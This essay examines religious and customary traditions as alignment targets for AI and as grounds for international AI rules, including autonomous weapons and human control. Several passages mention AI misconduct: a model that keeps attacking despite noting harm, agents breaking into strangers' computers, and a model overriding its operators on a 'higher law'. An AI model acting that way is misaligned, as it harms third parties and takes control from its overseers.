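In one exchange, a Catholic has to decide for a dying father whether to accept medical help to end his life. GPT-5.6 Terra first recommended palliative care and a priest, in line with Church teaching, and scored +1. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside for a moment, it gave considerable weight to the father's own choice and scored −1. Kadous and colleagues count this as a collapse under pressure, but an adult may have good reasons to want a secular view as well. A fairer standard would let the model give that view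 if it made clear that the view departs from Church teaching.

The evidence is thinner outside Islam. The Jewish dilemmas come from *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century book on character, and the Buddhist ones from the *Dhammapada*, a collection of verses. The dilemmas don't test Jewish law (halakhah) or the Buddhist monastic code. Reviewers competent in the relevant tradition checked the Jewish, Catholic and Sunni material, but not the Buddhist or Taoist. None of the eight traditions is Hindu or African.

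Giving good advice is also easier than acting on it. Kadous and colleagues describe VirtueBench, a test by the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence in which the model has to make the choice itself and the virtuous option has a downside. Models that could identify the virtue in the abstract chose it far less often in these scenarios, and they did worst on courage. But the choices are still hypothetical. Mythos 5 could mention possible harm and still keep attacking, so a test of religious norms should include tasks in which the model can do actual damage.

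### Buddhist and Chinese experiments

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building Buddhist ideas into how a system thinks, instead of training it on Buddhist rules. The ideas are mindfulness, emptiness (the teaching that nothing has a fixed, independent essence), non-duality (seeing no sharp line between self and others) and care. The paper takes emptiness to mean, for an AI system, that no value is true in every context and that the system should hold its goals loosely. It would then be less likely to pursue one narrow goal whatever the consequences.

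The paper expresses this with a formula for a quantity that the system tries to keep as small as possible:

F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / ( p(o|s) p(s)ᵅ ) ] ds

Here s is a possible state of affairs and o is what the system observes. The term p(s) represents the beliefs and goals the system starts with, p(o|s) measures how well each possibility fits the observations, and q(s) is what the system ends up believing. The number α sets how much those starting beliefs and goals count. Suppose a system begins with odds of nine to one in favour of staying out of strangers' computers, and the evidence is neutral. If α is 1, the odds stay at nine to one, but if α is one half, they fall to three to one.

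The example shows the weakness of the proposal, because a lower α loosens good commitments as much as bad ones. A model that tends to explain away evidence of harm may need firmer commitments about strangers' property. Care could supply them, but only if the system held care more firmly than its other values, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no value always holds. The Buddhist monastic code is less flexible, since a monk who intentionally kills a person loses his place in the order whatever his view of emptiness. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026) offers a framework for testing whether such principles improve models, but so far it has only preliminary results from mental health.

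*ABench* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,895 handwritten scenarios about Chinese cultural values. Each scenario gives the model a role, such as doctor or diplomat, and a question with a logical trap or a misleading premise. The models had significant gaps in handling particular values and in resisting the traps. Assigning a role makes the test more Confucian in form, but it still measures only how a model answers questions, not how it acts in that role.

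### What AI companies have asked religious leaders

Most leading AI companies do not spend time with priests, rabbis or Buddhist leaders, according to Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us*. Anthropic is the main exception. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company mainly wants to learn how good character forms and holds up under pressure, and does not want to align its models with any one tradition's worldview.

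The discussions included meetings with 15 Christian leaders in the spring of 2026. Attendees told Scientific American (*The pope is warning about AI*) that the meetings were meant to help refine Claude's constitution. Anthropic and OpenAI also joined a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York. Gizmodo's *Anthropic has added several more religions* lists the New York Board of Rabbis, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and the Sikh Coalition among the participants.

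It is harder to tell what the meetings with Christian leaders changed. They took place after Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, so they could not have influenced that version, though the company did seek comments from people of different traditions while writing it. In its May account, Anthropic says it hopes the new conversations will inform the constitution but identifies no passage that they changed.

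The clearest result comes from an experiment Anthropic ran after a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Participants had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built it into the model's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests. The company gives no figures and does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The idea draws on how communities help people behave well, not on any religion's rulings, and it at least addresses what a model does as well as what it says.

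An attendee left one gathering convinced that wisdom traditions have a key role (*I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, Religion News Service, 2026). Advocates of AI regulation and safety were sceptical (*Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The invited leaders have no power over the result, which is one reason for caution. The Whanganui iwi nominate one of the two people who speak for their river, whereas an AI company chooses whom to invite and which advice to take. Anthropic's account does not name the groups it met, so outsiders cannot tell whether any indigenous authority took part.

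### Tested wisdom and living believers

One reason to draw on these traditions is that communities have applied their norms to quarrels, debts, accidents and deaths for centuries, and have had time to notice which ones work. Most people also live by one of these traditions, at least in part, so a model that ignores them will serve its users badly. Models also already favour some religions over others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared the advice of 20 models on joining and leaving different religions. Nearly all discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged existing members to leave. Some models strongly favoured Buddhism, while others strongly disfavoured it.

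A rule's long survival is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because it shows only that a community, or at least the people in charge, could live with the rule. Slavery, blood money for women at half the rate for men, and the execution of a rebel's sons all lasted for centuries. The traditions' methods of revising rules deserve more trust than any particular rule. The rabbis, for example, replaced the ox owner's death sentence with a payment. But a developer who keeps only the rules that modern people accept should acknowledge choosing them by some other standard.

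Most people live by a tradition, which is a good reason to adapt advice to the person asking for it but a much weaker reason to let the user's religion govern how an agent treats other people. A model can explain to a Muslim how fiqh divides an estate, with a daughter usually receiving half of a son's share, but it should not apply that division to the family of someone who never chose it. The stranger in the break-in case has not agreed to the user's religion either, and is entitled to the same protection whatever the user believes.

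Disagreement within a tradition makes it hard to say which norms an AI should follow. Before writing the Protestant part of their test, Kadous and colleagues compared seven Protestant traditions on everyday pastoral questions. The traditions gave the same practical advice on 78% of the questions, and the test uses only questions on which they agree. This sensibly avoids favouring one church, but it leaves out many of the questions on which a believer would most want help. On those, a model could follow the Mishnah's example and state each view, who holds it and which one prevails.

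Rules written for humans also have to be adapted for machines. A machine cannot fast, and it has no reason to fear punishment after death. The duties of agents and trustees are easier to apply, but even these can be risky. A model that learned from the Talmud to obey God over the person it acts for might override its operators whenever it believed a higher law required this. Mencius's rule that ministers from outside the ruler's family should object and then leave is safer. An AI system could similarly refuse an order and explain why, without trying to take control.

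### A guardian's duty and a patient's preferences

Researchers can now train a language model on an unconscious patient's earlier decisions and values to predict what the patient would have wanted. Ahmad (2026), in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, argues that such a system cannot do the work of a *wali*, or guardian, because "no preference-trained model can answer" the guardian's questions. Under Islamic law, a guardian asks what the law requires and what serves the patient's welfare, not what the patient would have chosen. The doctor has a separate duty as a trustee, and a jurist advises in complex cases.

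This is a sound objection to using preferences as the target. It also applies to human ratings, because people who rate a chatbot's answers are reporting what they like. But it leaves open whether a model could answer the guardian's questions if developers trained it on legal texts or on a written account of a guardian's duties. Ahmad's other objection would still apply to that model, because Islamic ethics requires a mukallaf behind every morally significant act, and nearly all jurists deny that AI can be one. A well-trained model could therefore advise a guardian but not replace him. Nevins reaches a similar conclusion in halakhah by reserving life-and-death decisions for humans.

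The law that the guardian must follow is in dispute. Some jurists and councils accept brain death as death. Others hold that a patient whose heart still beats is alive and that switching off the ventilator is therefore killing. A third group declines to rule, because the Quran teaches that people know little about the soul. A hospital model built on the first view would classify as dead a patient whom other Muslims consider alive.

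Better measurement may not settle whether a patient has died. Ahmad imagines a monitor that reports an 87% probability that the brain has irreversibly lost its integrating function and a 13% probability of some remaining activity. Engineers usually consider it good practice to state uncertainty this way, but under the Islamic principle of precaution, doubt about whether someone is alive counts in favour of life. A doctor might use discretion to set aside a vague impression, but would find a recorded figure of 13% much harder to ignore.

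### Whether a machine may issue a ruling

Many religious authorities object to machines that give rulings, even if the machines can state the law correctly. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta warns that AI cannot distinguish true content from false. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious matters.

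These objections rest on two grounds. One is that models make mistakes, an objection that becomes less persuasive as they improve. The other is that a mufti needs moral integrity, sincere intention and an understanding of the questioner's circumstances, and answers to God for the ruling. This objection still applies if models score higher on tests. A rabbi's responsum likewise draws its authority from the rabbi's standing, which a model does not have.

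Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, writes that chatbots are usually built to give one fluent answer, which can make a disputed question look settled. Jurists distinguish definitive from merely probable evidence and often say how confident they are. A chatbot's user may be unable to tell an invented ruling from a weak report or a respected minority view. Ahmad recommends that chatbots cite their sources, name the school they are following and show other authoritative opinions.

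Some religious authorities have nevertheless automated part of the work. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched "Virtual Ifta", which answers a fixed set of common questions by chat. Saudi Arabia has placed fatwa robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca. They give pilgrims answers that scholars have already approved, and connect them to a scholar for questions those answers do not cover. These systems only deliver rulings, so the scholars who approved the answers remain responsible.

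The objection to AI-issued rulings does not prevent developers from using religious norms as an alignment target. A shopkeeper who weighs goods honestly because his religion requires it is not issuing a fatwa, and neither is an agent that follows a religious norm by leaving a stranger's server alone. The distinction is less clear when an agent meets a case that no rule covers, reasons by analogy and acts on its own conclusion. The agent has then decided the question for its owner, much as a mufti would, but without any person's authority behind the decision. The Saudi robots pass unfamiliar questions to a scholar, and a similar practice would suit such an agent, which could stop and ask a person before going further.

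## Religious and customary norms in international rules for AI

An AI agent that stops to consult a person needs someone with the authority to answer. When the agent acts across borders, governments may disagree about who has that authority. An agent can break into a computer on another continent, and the victim may live under different rules from the company that runs the agent. Governments and religious bodies have published many texts on AI since 2020. Almost all call for humans to be accountable for what machines do, but none of those that draw on religion or custom requires anyone to compensate a victim.

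### The Riyadh Charter

The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) is an intergovernmental body with 53 member states. In September 2024 it launched the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World together with SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority. The members approved it unanimously at a meeting in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025).

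ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) cites three faults in existing charters as the reason the organisation wanted its own. They claim to be universal but disregard local cultures, they are too general to guide anyone, and they treat a ministry's use of AI the same way as a company's. ICESCO wanted a "local universal" instead, meaning principles that start from the moral life of the Islamic world but make sense to everyone.

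ICESCO describes principles that require human control of AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for victims to obtain redress and compensation. Providing for compensation goes further than the six conditions in the Fiqh Academy's Resolution 258. But in its account, ICESCO does not specify who must pay or whether a victim must prove fault. Two member states could therefore follow these principles and reach opposite results in the taxi case.

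ICESCO presents its charter as a continuation of texts like UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in 2021. The two overlap on human oversight, fairness, privacy and remedies. The charter's main addition is a principle of "truth and authenticity", which requires AI to contribute to human knowledge and respect the integrity of scholarship. A chatbot that explains how it works but invents a saying of the Prophet would meet a transparency standard but violate this principle.

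In its Recommendation, UNESCO tells states that responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons and that AI systems should not have legal personality, whereas the Fiqh Academy has only asked for a study of that question. On this point, the secular text is closer than the Academy's resolution to the position taken in most of the Doha papers.

Neither text is binding. In December 2025 ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to put the charter into effect through joint projects and training, but no member state was a party to it (ICESCO, 2025). The charter also led to an index of each country's readiness for AI, according to Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index*. A low ranking may embarrass a government, but it does not help someone an AI system has injured. Senior scholars at the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's Doha session wanted the Academy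 to include the charter in its final recommendations, ICESCO (2025) reported, but the resolution it adopted there only lists the charter among the documents its council had reviewed.

### Catholic teaching and the Rome Call

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) argues that only humans are moral agents, because only they can act freely, listen to conscience and accept the consequences. A machine therefore cannot be responsible for what it does, and people have to establish who is. The document concedes that this is difficult with systems that learn, since nobody can fully trace how they reach their results. It calls for someone to be accountable at each stage. Responsibility starts with those who develop, produce and manage a system, and users share it because they answer for "the power they have delegated".

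The Vatican's principle spreads responsibility more widely than most rabbis who have considered driverless cars would. They would exempt the passenger, while the principle would leave the passenger a small share, since someone who only picks a destination has delegated very little. The document also calls for regulation to keep all legal entities accountable for the consequences of AI, but it leaves legislators to decide how those entities would divide any compensation owed.

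Pope Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* explains that an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, carries much greater authority than a document like *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments wrote. Catholics owe an encyclical serious attention, but no state has to put it into law.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge, in February 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions, including Buddhism, joined in Hiroshima in 2024. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. None depends on a religious doctrine, which made it easier for so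 many to sign. Because the pledge is voluntary, it gives victims no claim against a company that breaks it.

### African and Indigenous texts

In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Union's human rights treaty, adopted a resolution on AI and robotics. It names Ubuntu among the African values that should guide these technologies. It also asks states to keep systems with far-reaching consequences under "meaningful human control" and to make this a principle of human rights law. The resolution is only a recommendation. It is an exception to Yilma's finding that continental bodies rarely mention Ubuntu in their work on AI. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is mostly a development plan for skills, data, computing and investment.

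Indigenous peoples have no organisation that can sign treaties for all of them. The best-known Indigenous text on AI is a position paper that Indigenous scholars and artists published in 2020 after workshops in Hawaii, and it expressly does not represent Indigenous peoples as a whole. Some contributors propose treating AI systems as kin within a network of mutual duties, instead of as tools or slaves. Kinship would give the people who build the systems more duties, so it does not excuse them from responsibility. A treaty that declared machines mere tools would reject this view for no practical gain.

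### Religious positions on autonomous weapons

Weapons are the hardest case for a shared rule because someone intends the harm, the victims are often foreigners, and the governments that would have to accept the rule own the weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group that governments set up on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

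*Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Berman, 2020) considers autonomous weapons under halakhah. Berman, a former Israeli tank commander, is not a pacifist, and notes that Jewish tradition permits and even commands killing in self-defence. He therefore accepts fixed defensive systems such as missiles that shoot down aircraft. He counts land mines among these systems, which is hard to justify because a mine kills a child as readily as a soldier. Most states have banned mines designed to kill people for that reason.

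Berman's objection to offensive weapons begins with the teaching that God created humans in his image. The Mishnah infers that destroying one life is like destroying all of humanity. In Genesis 9:6, God requires that a murderer's blood be shed "by humans", which suggests to him that even a justified killing needs a human to carry it out. Berman finds a similar concern in the rules on meat, which require a person to slaughter the animal.

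The Talmud considers what counts as a person's act in the case of a knife fixed to a waterwheel (Hullin 16a). If someone releases the water and the wheel's first movement kills the animal, the slaughter is valid because it came directly from a human act. If a later turn kills it, the slaughter is invalid. By analogy, if a drone searches for targets for hours after launch, its strike would not be the direct act of the person who launched it.

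These texts give weaker support than they appear to. The verse is about punishing murderers, and the rule on slaughter decides whether Jews may eat the meat, not whether the killing was wrong. Berman's argument about judgement is more persuasive. He thinks decisions about life and death need human discretion, and cites Rabbi Shlomo Goren's view that soldiers should show mercy as well as follow strict law. A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a family, and under the Talmud he should, because his duty to God comes before his duty to his commander.

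Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines may be more accurate, because they don't panic or take revenge. Suppose soldiers storming a building would kill five bystanders and an autonomous weapon would kill two. The Mishnah's teaching that each life is worth a whole world would then count in favour of the machine. Berman must then also argue either that it is wrong in itself for a person to die without any human decision, or that such weapons would lead to more killing overall. He takes the second possibility seriously, citing Peter Asaro's warning that a hacked weapon could start a war by accident.

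Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In November 2026 the Holy See called for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, according to INFOVATICANA's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). Nevins reached a similar position from Jewish sources. He would let autonomous weapons intercept missiles but not attack people. A ban defined by the target is fairly easy to state, but it is unclear how it would apply to a weapon that targets tanks and kills the crews inside.

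Classical Muslim jurists dealt with weapons that nobody could aim exactly. The eighth-century Hanafi jurist al-Shaybani allowed an army to use catapults against a besieged city even if the defenders sheltered behind Muslim children, as long as the attackers aimed at the enemy. If children died anyway, the attackers owed neither blood money nor a religious penance. The ruling depends on the attackers' intent to hit the enemy, and with an autonomous weapon, a jurist would have to look for that intent in the commander who launched it.

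### The Geneva decision

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The Holy See is a party, which gives it a formal veto that no other religious authority has.

On 5 September 2026 the parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with it. Shortly before, Pope Leo urged states to move towards a ban and wrote that AI must be "disarmed" (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee had already taken nearly the same position without appealing to God, calling "the autonomous targeting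 of humans by machines" a moral red line.

After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". They chose that phrase because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thoni, expects the drafters to separate weapons that the law of war already forbids from those that states may use under regulation. Most states had wanted a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

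### The argument from overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on a principle among people who accept it for different reasons. The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s is the usual example. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that its supporters agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The argument has four steps when applied to AI.

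1. Religious and customary traditions disagree about what a machine is and why it cannot answer for harm.
2. They nevertheless agree that human beings must answer for what machines do.
3. States can adopt a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.
4. So this rule could be part of international law.

The third step is sound, and some traditions give believers another reason to accept a rule that others wrote. Berman appeals to the halakhic principle that "the law of the kingdom is law", which some rabbis extend to the United Nations and international law. On that view, a Jew could have a religious duty to respect a weapons treaty even if he found its reasoning weak. Berman acknowledges that other rabbis, including Shlomo Aviner and Eliezer Melamed, refuse to subject national security to universal ethical limits. Muslim jurists can base a similar duty to respect treaties on the Quran's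 command to keep agreements.

In 2019 the parties to the weapons convention endorsed a version of the rule, the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The expert group's draft retained it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). Russia, the United States and the Holy See can all accept this principle, which supports the argument but also suggests that they give up little by accepting it.

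The different reasons may begin to matter if AI changes, because some of them depend on what machines lack.

| Source | Why humans must answer | If an AI system were conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Most Doha papers on capacity | AI lacks reason, free will and moral awareness | Weaker, unless the jurist relies on the lack of a soul |
| Nevins | A machine has no obligations and no free will | Mostly unchanged while no law binds the machine |
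| Vatican | Only human beings have a conscience and moral freedom | Probably unchanged, because moral agency belongs to the human person |
| Buddhist monastic code | Only a conscious mind can intend | Much weaker |
| Ubuntu | Everyone involved owes care to the people AI affects | Unchanged |

A treaty stating the rule without a reason would avoid choosing among the positions in this table. It might still lose some of its support if many people came to believe that machines have minds. A clause requiring states to review the rule after some years would be a sensible precaution.

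### Agreement on blame and disagreement on payment

The second step holds for moral blame but much less for compensation. In the taxi case, Jordan's rule on machines would normally make whoever controls the car pay. Under Rabbi Ohayon's view, the owner would owe nothing, and the family might have no claim under halakhah. Jordan and Rabbi Ohayon can still both sincerely affirm that humans answer for machines, because neither blames the car.

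The gap is wider in war. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that breaks the law of war may have to pay compensation, and it is responsible for acts by "persons forming part of its armed forces". It owes nothing for bystanders killed in a lawful attack, much as al-Shaybani's besiegers owed nothing. An autonomous weapon is not a person, so a government might argue that a killing by one was nobody's act. Drafters could fix this by treating whatever the weapon does as the act of the state that launched it. No tradition that holds machines cannot answer for their acts has a reason to object to such a rule, but the families of people killed in lawful attacks would still receive nothing.

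### What "human control" requires

Most campaigners want human control over the weapon as well as someone to blame afterwards, but governments use "human control" to describe very different arrangements. Delegates were already debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

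Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack armed men. Control might mean that an officer approves each attack, that she watches the drone and can stop it, or that she chooses the valley, time limit and type of target before launch without supervising it afterward. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. The third arrangement could satisfy that reading, but it would not satisfy the Holy See because the drone would still select people to kill.

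The word "human" was also in dispute, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". Without it, a government could claim that one program supervising another counts as control. Under halakhah, an owner who leaves an ox with a guardian who lacks understanding has not guarded it, and the same reasoning supports the amendment.

Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight has to cover a weapon's entire life cycle, not only the moment of attack. This makes sense because an officer with ten seconds to approve a target cannot correct a fault in how engineers trained the software. But if control during design and testing counts, a government that wants to do less may offer it as a substitute for control during the attack, so a rule would have to require both.

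The overlapping consensus supports human control less than advocates of control may expect, because people can be responsible for things they no longer control. The Buddhist code expels a monk who digs a pit to kill whoever falls in, even if he is miles away when someone does. By the same logic, the officer at dinner is fully responsible for the drone. A tradition can therefore hold humans responsible for machines and still permit the third arrangement. Forbidding it requires an additional argument, such as Berman's about discretion or the Holy See's about human dignity, which the traditions do not all share.

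### Religious language and state interests

Governments have reasons to present their policies in religious terms, and the Riyadh Charter may reflect Saudi Arabia's wish to lead on AI as much as it reflects fiqh. ICESCO lists seven principles behind the agreement to implement the charter: fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, humanity, and benefits for society and the environment. These match almost word for word the principles that the Saudi authority had already issued for its own country, and they omit truth and authenticity, the charter's most distinctive idea. ICESCO also speaks openly about the standing of Islamic countries in the international debate on AI ethics.

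One way to test a government's sincerity is to see whether it accepts the principle of human control when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and Saudi Arabia abstained. An abstention is weak evidence, since a government may dislike the forum or the wording. The next two years in Geneva will provide a better test, because the states that approved the charter's call for human control can support or resist binding rules there.

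The Holy See faces less temptation, but its position also requires almost no sacrifice, because it has no such weapons to give up. Companies that sign the Rome Call are more open to the charge, since they gain a religious endorsement and keep full control of their products. This doesn't show that the principles are wrong. When a government publicly calls human control an Islamic duty, its scholars and citizens can also hold it to that standard, if it lets them speak.

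### A clause drawn from the common ground

A treaty clause that most of these traditions could support would be short. It might contain four duties:

- No state, company or person may avoid responsibility by pleading that an autonomous system made the decision.
- Anyone who puts a dangerous system into use must first name a human being who understands it and has the power to stop it.
- They must keep records and investigate when the system kills or seriously injures someone.
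- States must make sure that the victim of an unlawful act has a person or institution to claim from.

The ban on blaming the machine has the broadest support. Mencius rejects the excuse of a killer who blames his weapon, and the Vatican's account of moral agency also supports the ban. The duty to name someone follows the law of guardians, which requires a guardian to be able to guard the ox. The duty to investigate has a precedent in Deuteronomy, where the elders of the nearest town must account publicly for an unsolved killing. The last duty has weaker support, because halakhah leaves liability for some indirect harm to the judgement of heaven, but a rabbi could still accept it as the law of the kingdom.

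The clause could not specify whether the maker, the owner or the operator pays, whether the victim must prove fault, or how much is owed for a death, because the traditions give incompatible answers. Each state would have to choose its own rule or set up a compensation fund. The clause also could not explain why machines are not answerable, since Buddhists would reject a reference to souls, and those who regard AI as kin would reject a reference to mere tools. A permanent ban on legal personality for AI, which UNESCO recommends, would pre-empt the study that the Fiqh Academy has requested.

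A ban on weapons that select people as targets would also have to be separate from this clause. The Holy See, the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross all want such a ban, and it would protect more people than the four duties combined. But it rests on a claim about how human beings may be killed, and people can agree that someone must answer for a killing without accepting that claim.
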